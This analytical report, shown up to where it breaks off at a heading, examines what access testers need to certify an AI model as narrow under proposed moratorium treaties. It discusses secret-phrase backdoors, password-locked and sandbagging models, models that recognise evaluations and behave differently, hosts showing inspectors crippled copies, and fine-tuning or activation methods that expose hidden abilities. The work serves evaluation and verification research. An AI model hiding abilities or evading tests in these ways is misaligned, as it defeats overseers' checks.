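# How much access testers need to certify an AI model as narrow

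## What a narrowness certificate claims and what testers can be given

A training moratorium is an agreed halt or cap on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above some size or level of ability. Its supporters want to stop the development of ever more general models before somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. Most proposals exempt narrow models, which can do only a fixed, limited set of tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein or steering a car. Testers then have to check whether a model described as narrow really is, and a narrowness certificate is their finding that it qualifies for the exemption. What they can find out depends on how much access the host, the company or state that owns the model, gives them to the model's answers, its inner workings, and the data and code that produced it.

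No government has adopted such a moratorium, but proposals have been drafted. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction, has published two versions of a full treaty. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an international agency to run the regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature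 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised it that November and moved most of the checking to the United States and China.

### Why a moratorium would spare narrow models

Both versions measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. They prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring, while smaller runs face no oversight. For models that predate the treaty, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the price of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars. A run of that size uses slightly less computation than went into DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models from 2025.

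MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much computation is used to train them. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before its training is finished, and MIRI thinks it may be too late by then. Computation can be counted in advance, but the count doesn't distinguish a protein model from a chatbot, so a cap low enough to stop dangerous general models also stops large narrow ones.

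MIRI thinks narrow models can be allowed because the system it fears is one that outthinks people in every domain, and a model confined to reading medical scans brings nobody much closer to that. Allowing them also preserves their benefits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the later text lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the permitted applications. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which pairs its restrictions with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly proposes closing off uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while continuing to build many other forms of AI.

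MIRI chose computation as its measure so that nobody would have to judge a model's abilities in advance, but exempting large narrow training runs makes that judgement necessary again. The exemption also gives anyone with a general model a reason to call it narrow.

### What Article IV makes a party hand over

Article IV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, which covers training, lets the agency exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These "carveouts" need the agreement of two-thirds of the agency's Executive Council, and the agency's director must deem them safe. An exempted activity may involve training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or its runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may be presumed approved. The council has fifteen members, so ten votes would be enough on the council even if the United States or China objected.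 In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only those two states, and either can veto.

Before a run in the monitored band starts, the host must send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the computation. It must also give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data. The host logs this access as closely as the data's sensitivity warrants, and safeguards protect against copying. The agency may refuse the run if it gets too little access to the data. It has 30 days to respond, which it may extend by giving notice, and silence counts as approval. Once training starts, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive stages, including the finished one. It can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

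In Scher and colleagues' stricter version, inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, the code may use only techniques on an approved list, and no inspector may carry data or storage devices out of the building.

Two gaps matter for narrow models. First, the earlier text explicitly applies the reporting duties to the monitored band, while a narrow run above the cap proceeds simply "with ISIA oversight" (ISIA is the agency), and what the host of such a run must show is left open. Second, code and data are available before training, when there is no model to test, and the finished model is available only after the exemption has already allowed the training run. A separate provision, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIII*, covers testing. It lets agency officials evaluate declared models at the agency's own sites or in monitored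 computing clusters. Its stated purpose is to inform revisions of the treaty's thresholds, so certifying one model as narrow would be a new use for it.

Testers could make two harmful mistakes: certifying a model that has general abilities or can cheaply be given them (a false pass), or refusing to certify a model that is narrow (a false alarm). The treaty text presumes that unauthorised training beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a developer who went ahead after a false alarm would be accused of the treaty's most serious breach.

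### Three claims and a condition

Neither version of the treaty defines "narrow". Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, in a proposal for legal liability, define a narrow AI as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its makers designed and trained it. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as having strong generality, and the protein-structure model AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators as lacking it. His test for generality depends partly on whether a model has a significant ability to learn new tasks, which concerns what the model could become.

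Calling a model narrow can mean several different things, and a model can be narrow in one sense but not in another. Suppose a company takes a general language model and trains it further until it answers questions about proteins and declines everything else. The model does no general tasks in ordinary use, so the *as-delivered claim* is true.

A determined tester may still get the model to write software by rewording the request, giving it worked examples, connecting it to other programs or switching off a filter. These are forms of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The *elicitation claim* is that no such effort brings out general abilities.

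The *retraining claim* is that nobody can cheaply train those abilities into the model, or back into it. This claim looks most doubtful for the protein assistant, whose general skills may be dormant rather than gone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. Those experiments concerned refusals of harmful requests, so they suggest that narrowed models may have a similar weakness but don't measure it. A model trained from scratch on protein sequences alone would have no general skills to restore, but a list of protein questions might not be enough to tell it apart from the assistant.

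Lawmakers have started to write the retraining claim into their definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. MIRI's treaty has no equivalent wording in its exemptions. It counts further training of a finished model as a training run, but it leaves a good deal of room for retraining because runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to do that much. MIRI puts the cost of a run a hundred times larger at a million dollars, which suggests roughly ten thousand dollars for a run of this size. Under the current text, the owner of a certified narrow model could spend that on broadening it without telling the agency.

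All three claims presuppose that the model the testers examined is the model people use (the *identity condition*). This can fail without bad faith, since developers may change a model substantially in the weeks between testing and release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A host can also violate the condition deliberately by showing inspectors a crippled copy. What looks from outside like one model may also be a general model behind a filter that blocks off-topic requests, and a tester who sees only the answers cannot study the two separately.

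### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

Which of these claims a tester can examine depends on which parts of the model they can access. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine what the arithmetic does. Training sets the weights, and they don't change until someone trains the model again. Companies guard the weights because anyone with a copy of them and the code to run them has the model.

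*Activations* are the intermediate results a network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. Researchers examine them for traces of information the model has picked up, including information that never appears in its answer.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones. The *gradient* records, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training consists of repeating one step a great many times:

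new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

*Fine-tuning* is the same procedure applied to a finished model with a smaller set of examples. Testers can also take the gradient with respect to the input to see which changes would push the model hardest toward the behaviour they are looking for. This works smoothly for images, but text is made of separate units that cannot change by tiny amounts, so testers of language models need one of several workarounds.

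### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues borrow their main categories from software security. With *black-box access*, testers choose inputs and see outputs, so they can use standard test questions, hand-written attempts to trick the model and automated searches that try many prompts. *Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which a search can use to measure whether it is getting closer to the output it seeks. *White-box access* lets testers fine-tune the model and see all its internals, including weights, activations and gradients. *De facto white-box access* falls between grey and white. Testers can run any procedure they like on the model through a controlled interface, but they cannot copy its weights. In their scheme, this permits every testing technique that full white-box access does.

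Their remaining category, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The most important part for narrowness is *training-record access*, meaning access to the data, code and logs from training. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself, since a tester could have every training file without being able to query the model, or have the weights without knowing how they were trained. Because the records describe a process, testers still need some way to confirm that they belong to the model being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit for a related reason: it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination.

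Charnock and colleagues divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the host tells them and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they relate to the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects. They wrote the levels for tests of dangerous abilities in large general models, so the levels apply only loosely to certifying narrowness.

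| Level | The model | The training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, including written reasoning; checkpoints; a version without harmlessness training; safety filters on or off | Excluded topics and sources; hazardous topics included; subjects covered in fine-tuning | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning on the testers' own data | As for AL1 | At least 20 working days |
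| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a loss of the testers' choosing | Detailed breakdown of contents; how the developer selected and filtered the data | More than 20 working days |

Outside testers of recent models have sometimes had a week. Measured against this scale, MIRI's Article IV is stronger on access to records than on access to the model. It gives the agency all the code and, under supervision, all the data, while AL3 offers a breakdown. For the model itself, it provides for checkpoints and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that hasn't been written. Its 30 days are about 20 working days, but they are for reviewing a plan.

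The two taxonomies disagree about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the testers' own data as grey-box, and count it as white-box only when testers can also specify the loss. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so the difference is unlikely to reflect rival schools of thought. Companies already sell fine-tuning through interfaces that don't reveal the weights, which can be described either as a deep operation or as a shallow form of access. The label matters for a narrowness certificate because fine-tuning is the direct test of the retraining claim. A treaty that promised inspectors "grey-box access" without defining it would leave unclear whether they could fine-tune the model.

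The table below shows how well testers can check each claim at each level of access. "Direct" means that they can try the thing itself, though this falls short of proving that an ability is absent.

| Access | As-delivered claim | Elicitation claim | Retraining claim | Identity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Direct, for the inputs tried | Direct but limited to prompts, tools and any filters the host will switch off | No direct test | Weak: testers can compare answers with those of the model in use |
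| Grey-box | Direct, with less noise where testers see probabilities | Stronger: probabilities guide the search | Direct only if it includes fine-tuning, and within the host's limits | Somewhat better: probabilities give a finer comparison |
| White-box | Direct, and testers can separate the model from its filters | Strongest: gradients guide the search, and activations may reveal unused abilities | Direct: testers choose the data and the loss | Strong if testers can also compare the weights with those in use |
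| Training-record | Indirect: shows what the model had the chance to learn | Indirect: suggests which abilities to look for | Indirect: shows whether the developer started from a general model | None alone; testers must match the records to the model |

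## What mathematics says each level of access can establish

Testers can show that a model is not narrow with one clear success on a task outside its declared list. If a supposed protein model writes a working web server, they can refuse the certificate. To certify a model as narrow, they have to show that no input, no form of elicitation and, for the retraining claim, no cheap course of further training would produce such a success. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the same imbalance across the field. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while safety research has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things.

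*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. In an early run of CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. A later team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. It would therefore have been wrong to certify from the first result that the model lacked this skill. Barnett and Thiergart both work at MIRI. Their argument fits the institute's preference for counting computation, but it also implies that the exemption for narrow models in MIRI's treaty is harder to police.

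### What a run of failed tests shows

Suppose testers have black-box access. They draw n tasks at random from a large pool of tasks outside the model's list, and the model fails every one. Let p be the fraction of the whole pool on which it would succeed. The chance that it fails one random task is 1 − p, so the chance that it fails n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then look for the value of p at which an unbroken run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

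(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failures and no successes, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many, so getting below one in a million takes about three million.

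AI testers often calculate this badly. The usual error bar depends on the observed success rate, so with no successes its width is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this problem and recommends other standard intervals that avoid it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious formula that also allows for error in the other direction. With no successes, it gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n, or 0.37% after 1,000 tests.

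The tests must also be independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that error bars are wrong when questions fall into related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A narrowness test could easily have this problem. If 1,000 tasks consist of 50 variations on each of 20 skills, and a model either has a skill or lacks it, then testers have effectively run only 20 tests, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. The tasks must also be impossible to pass by luck. Otherwise a model that really is narrow will get a few multiple-choice questions right by chance and appear to have abilities it lacks.

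Even a correct bound covers only the pool that testers sampled and the way they queried the model. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly ran one language model on one prompt, looking for harmful answers. They found none at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word). The weights and prompt were the same, but a bound calculated at 0.7 would not have been reliable at 1.0. The GPT-4 Turbo result is the same problem on a larger scale, with new tools instead of a new temperature.

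Rare inputs are a worse problem. Suppose a host builds a general model that behaves like a protein model until somebody types a secret phrase. If the phrase isn't in the testers' pool, the model will fail every test, however many they run. The resulting bound on its success rate will be true for that pool but won't reveal the hidden abilities. There is a partial remedy for behaviour that is rare but doesn't depend on a secret phrase. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, even when it hadn't done so. The highest of those probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But the method needs a trend to extrapolate, and a model with a secret phrase may show none until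 someone types it.

The bound has no bearing at all on the retraining claim. It describes one set of weights, and fine-tuning produces another.

### From a pass to a probability

A regulator mostly wants to know how likely a certified model is to be secretly general. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance that a certified model is general = g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

Here g is the share of applicants that are secretly general, d is the share of those that testing catches, and f is the share of narrow models that it wrongly fails. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants are secretly general. If testing catches 30% of them and never fails a narrow model, 970 models pass, and 70 of those are general.

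| General models caught | False-alarm rate | General models that pass | Narrow models that pass | Chance that a certified model is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70 | 900 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0% | 1 | 900 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

Passing a test that catches 30% of cheats lowers the regulator's suspicion only from 10% to 7.2%, which hardly justifies an inspection. If the test catches 90%, suspicion falls to about 1.1%, and the certificate begins to provide useful evidence.

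Adding a 20% false-alarm rate raises the chance that a passing model is general only from 1.1% to 1.4%. But testers now refuse a fifth of the narrow models. Of the 270 models refused, 180 are narrow, so a refused model is twice as likely to be narrow as general. A certifier who reports only how many general models the test catches leaves out how many narrow ones it refuses, which is the number honest developers care about most.

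The result also depends on the starting figure of 10% for the share of applicants who cheat. If an exemption were the only legal way to train a large model, people with large general models would apply for it. If half of applicants were cheating, a test that catches 90% of them with no false alarms would leave a 9.1% chance that a certified model is general.

A test's detection rate also depends on the model being tested. A thousand tasks drawn at random from a pool will catch almost every model that succeeds on 1% of the pool and about 63% of models that succeed on 0.1%, but none whose ability appears only after a secret phrase. Experimenters have measured detection rates by planting abilities in models, but these rates apply to the hiding methods they chose.

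### Models built to pass

Several papers from 2026 prove that black-box testing can fail no matter how well testers analyse the model's answers. How much this matters for certifying a model as narrow depends on the papers' assumptions.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model with a hidden mode triggered by a small fraction ε of test inputs. On all other inputs, it gives the same answers as a safe model. The chance that m random tests all miss the hidden mode is (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is 0.1%, testers need about 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, in line with the 3/n rule (3/0.001 = 3,000), and about 4,606 for a 99% chance.

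Srivastava's theorem adds the case where the trigger is much more common in use than in testing. Call its frequency in use δ, and let L be the difference in harm between the two modes on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method testers use to estimate the harm in use, their average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

This formula applies to narrowness if any successful off-list task counts as a harm of 1. If the trigger appears in 0.1% of tests but in half of real use, and testers run 100 tests, the formula gives an unavoidable error of about 11 percentage points. Better statistical methods can't reduce this error, because nine times in ten the trigger never appears in the tests and the transcript is exactly what a safe model would have produced.

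Srivastava proves that letting testers choose each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered at random and no answer hints at where to look next. But the proof covers only hidden behaviour that is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, which would be of little value to a cheating host. To show that behaviour can be common in use and invisible in tests, Srivastava uses cryptography and assumes that users hold a secret the testers lack. That result fails if testers can run the model's internal check themselves, which white-box access might allow but black-box access doesn't.

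These theorems all concern deliberately constructed models, and Srivastava says explicitly that they don't imply ordinary training produces such models. For most AI testing, that is a good reason not to worry much. It is less reassuring under a moratorium, because a host that wants to keep a forbidden general model has a strong reason to construct the kind of model the theorems describe.

The theorems also assume that the hidden model imitates a safe one perfectly. Of their assumptions, this one looks least realistic for general chatbots, because a strong chatbot imitating a weak one has to reproduce the weak one's mistakes in believable proportions across every subject. Imitating a narrow model may be much easier. A genuine protein model asked for a poem returns an error message, and a filter in front of a general model can return the same message.

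*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains why testing can expose a weak model that poses as a strong one but cannot reliably expose a strong model that poses as a weak one, which is what a narrowness certificate requires. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to give both the same answer, so testers who know that the answers should differ will catch it, but a model that can tell them apart can still answer as though it couldn't. Harder questions don't help against an exact imitation. A better judge of the answers helps only when the imitation is flawed, and even then it shows only that the model differs from the one it copies, which doesn't prove that the host hid anything.

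Mahran proves that a suitable imitation exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it. The proof also assumes that the model is fixed and carries no memory from one test to the next. Testers who fine-tune the model or add random noise to its weights are examining a different model, so the theorem doesn't cover those tests.

If the model can recognise a test, it needs to keep up the imitation only while being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that when a model's behaviour can depend on clues that it is under evaluation, a clean result shows only that it belongs to the group of models that behave well under that evaluation. The paper is about a model's aims, but the argument also applies to its abilities. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro used simple fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It complied perfectly when prompts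 openly signalled an evaluation and behaved less consistently when they only implied one. A small model and ordinary methods were enough, so the assumption is easy to satisfy. Testers can make it less likely to hold by drawing their questions from real use and sending them through the ordinary product. An inspection at an agency's own site, which MIRI's treaty permits, could give the model many clues that it is being tested.

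*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that choose actions, such as robots. When many versions of a system perform almost equally well and differ only in a few scattered situations, the number of queries an audit needs can grow exponentially. The paper also shows how to shrink the problem given a trusted reference for normal behaviour. A car company could perhaps supply one, but a host with a new kind of model might have nothing to compare it with.

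In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more queries could sometimes make up for less access when measuring the fairness of small models. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input. Substituted answers are more relevant to a narrowness certificate, since a host could pass off another model's answers as those of the model under test.

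### What the weights add

Testers who have the weights and the code that runs them have, in principle, all the information they need to settle the as-delivered claim and much of the elicitation claim, but they may lack the computing power to extract it.

An exact check for narrowness would determine whether any input makes the model do a forbidden task. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied basic problems of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, including whether a transformer accepts any input and whether two transformers accept the same inputs. Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network's description. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related proof by Ayushi Agarwal about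 checking whether a system behaves as intended on every input. The problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method solves every case quickly, and no method can solve every case for architectures that can carry out any computation.

These worst-case results show that exact checking fails for some networks, but a given protein model may not be one of them. The strictest impossibility result also assumes unlimited memory, which no deployed model has. However, a cheating host can choose which network to submit, and even an honest host has little reason to build a model that is easy to check unless certification requires it.

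*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that testers cannot efficiently find some hidden behaviour even when they have the weights, so white-box access cannot be guaranteed to be enough in every case. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers particular learning methods, so it doesn't establish that every large language model can hide abilities this well.

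White-box testers usually hope to detect a hidden ability from the model's activations. They can train a *probe*, a small program that uses the activations to detect whether some feature is present. A positive reading from a reliable probe is good evidence, but a negative reading is weaker, because Mahran proves that a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states cannot show that the model treats them alike. Srivastava calculates how many samples testers would need if they had a probe that detected the hidden mode better than chance, but assumes that they already have one, and building it is most of the work when nobody has seen the ability.

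White-box access is more useful for proving that an ability exists. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so its possible answers to a prompt form a branching tree, with a known probability on every branch. Nazeri and colleagues use activations to steer a search towards the harmful branches, then add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer. When harmful answers are rare, random sampling often misses them and gives a minimum of zero. Testers could use the steered search to prove that a supposedly narrow model sometimes writes software. If it found nothing, they still couldn't rule this out, because some branches would remain unexplored.

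The black-box theorems assume that the model stays fixed, so testers who can fine-tune it are in a better position. If modest training makes a protein model competent at programming, the retraining claim is false, whatever the host intended. If it doesn't, testers have learned only that their own data, method and budget were not enough, and somebody else's might be. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers cannot fine-tune for abilities they have no examples of, such as new kinds of cyberattack. This objection is weaker for narrowness, because testers do have examples of ordinary writing, arithmetic and programming, and a model that could easily learn those would already fail to qualify as narrow.

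*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that testers can sometimes reduce or remove hidden behaviour without detecting it or seeing the weights. In certain mathematical problems, anyone can work out the answer for one input from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. The method uses this property, so a user never has to submit the particular input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It depends on the true task having a suitable structure, so a host would have to show that protein prediction or driving has it.

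A certifier could also apply the idea of overwriting more broadly, by requiring the host to retrain the model heavily on permitted data or to restrict its outputs to a fixed format such as atomic coordinates. A format restriction can secure the as-delivered claim without anyone knowing what the weights contain. It does little for the retraining claim, because whoever holds the weights can remove the restriction. Heavy retraining overwrites the weights themselves, but testers then have to show that it worked, which means proving another negative.

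### Why training records are a different kind of evidence

Testers can only sample a model's possible inputs, because there are far too many to search, but its training data are a finite list. Software can therefore scan every item for English prose or computer code, with no sampling error. Reading a random sample establishes much less. If inspectors read 1,000 random documents and find no general text, then by the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the documents could still contain some. In a trillion-word collection with documents of similar length, that could be three billion words.

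Inspectors can also use records to trace the sources of a model's abilities, which are its training data, the weights it started from, and any later changes to it. If they can rule out every source of general ability, they can conclude that the model is narrow without finding the right question to ask it. This works even against a secret phrase, because a model that never learned to program has no programming ability for a host to lock away or for retraining to revive.

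The inference is only as reliable as the list of sources, which can omit behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies hidden behaviour trained in through the labels on a model's examples, meaning the answers the model should learn to give. Kaneko proves that a defender with the weights and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the behaviour. If the training procedure could learn the rule from those examples, the defender can learn it by running the same procedure. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The theorem doesn't cover how the defender would notice that such a rule exists or where to get examples of it.

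Kaneko also lists routes that the labels don't reveal. An attacker can tailor the training inputs, interfere with the random numbers used in training, write directly to the weights, or have the finished model call an outside system. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, controlling the random numbers alone was enough to plant a backdoor, even with the prescribed data and training algorithm. Complete records for a narrowness certificate would therefore have to cover the data, the code, the starting weights, the random numbers, every change after training, and any other system the model calls in use. The code and data that MIRI's treaty requires before a training run would leave several of these routes open.

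Records help most when their errors are independent of the errors in testing. In the invented example above, suppose testing catches 90% of secretly general models and a check of the records independently catches 90% of the ones testing misses. Together they catch 99%, and the chance that a certified model is general falls from 1.1% to 0.1%. If every host that can fool the tests can also forge the records, checking the records adds nothing.

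In Mahran's more precise version of this point, a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what every other source also fails to reveal, provided that testers check the sources against one another. A log that the model cannot write to is one of these other sources. But under a moratorium, the host is more likely to cheat than the model, and the host writes the log, runs the model and decides what inspectors see. The host's records count as independent evidence only if someone else collected them during training, or if inspectors can tie them to the finished weights, for instance cryptographically.

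Inspectors who infer from "the data contained only proteins" that "the model has no general abilities" are also assuming they know which abilities a given set of data can produce. No theorem establishes this, and no amount of record-keeping can remove the assumption. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models can develop abilities nobody predicted from their data, and that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people miss. A model trained from scratch on protein sequences alone is very unlikely to have learned to write software. If the training data also included the scientific papers that describe those sequences, the records would show a great deal of English, and inspectors would need experiments to find out how much general ability the model gained from it.

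## Experiments in which testers looked for planted abilities

To measure how often testers miss a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one, so they plant it. Typically they train a model to do well at a task only under some condition, such as a password in the prompt, and then see what testers without the password can find. Some experiments measure how much of a known hidden ability each method can bring out. In others, testers have to tell altered models from unaltered ones. This is closer to a certifier's job, and testers have done much worse at it.

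### Bringing out an ability known to be there

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these experiments by training open language models with about 7 billion weights to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in programs and answering multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks that called for long answers, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

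The examples had to be good. Demonstrations written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them well short of their performance with the password. For cases without good demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability on the two programming tasks but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model found too few correct answers for training to reward.

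*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The study used password-locked models and a tougher kind, called circuit-broken, whose extra training diverts the activations each time the model runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, while steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and Hofstätter's team recommended it.

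Le and colleagues then overturned part of that finding. They found a direction along which the model's activations differed between honest and locked behaviour, and set the activations to the honest value along it rather than adding a pattern to them. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, matching fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. But for these password-locked models, they took the honest value from the model running with its password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. None of their fixed edits restored the circuit-broken model.

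*Activation Flow* (2026) presents a method that does not need honest activations. Given 40 questions with correct answers, it raised average accuracy on six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning. But the questions had four choices, so blind guessing would score 25%. A score of 5% is itself evidence of hidden ability, because a model has to contain the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A host trying to pass an inspection would be unlikely to submit such a model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes edits to selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The edits brought out hidden ability and had little effect on accuracy where the model was already answering honestly. If that result holds up in a blinded test, the method could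 reduce false alarms.

A host might also sincerely try to remove an ability and fail. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, after eight "unlearning" methods had suppressed its knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They attacked each version with five methods that change only the prompt and six that alter the weights or activations. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied another prompt attack and kept its details from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

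Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After unlearning with the method that Che and colleagues rated best, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A black-box tester, limited to prompts, would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks in the study used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

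One unlearning method, TAR, mostly withstood the attacks, with a score of 36% after the strongest one, but its models could barely hold a conversation. That would make a chatbot useless, though it might not matter to the maker of a narrow model. Incoherence alone did not protect a model, since those from another method, Grad Diff, were just as incoherent and tampering still brought their biology score back to 67%.

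### Why fine-tuning recovers so much

A tester who relies on prompts has to find an input that brings out the ability. Fine-tuning removes the need for that input, because training pushes the weights towards the right answers regardless of what was suppressing them. If the ability is intact, training only has to change the mechanism that controls when the model uses it.

Le and colleagues observed such a switch directly in one small model by gradually moving the activations from the locked value to the honest one. Accuracy stayed low until the activations were about 60% of the way there, then jumped. This suggests that a password lock is a thin layer over an intact ability, which would explain why a few examples undo it.

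The small number of examples is also the best evidence that the ability was there beforehand. One solved problem is too little to teach programming, so a model that programs well after training on one could very probably program already. This inference gets weaker as testers use more examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or reintroduces it.

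Fine-tuning was the most reliable method in these experiments. It exposes less of the model than editing activations does, because testers can fine-tune through an interface without seeing the weights.

### Telling altered models from honest ones

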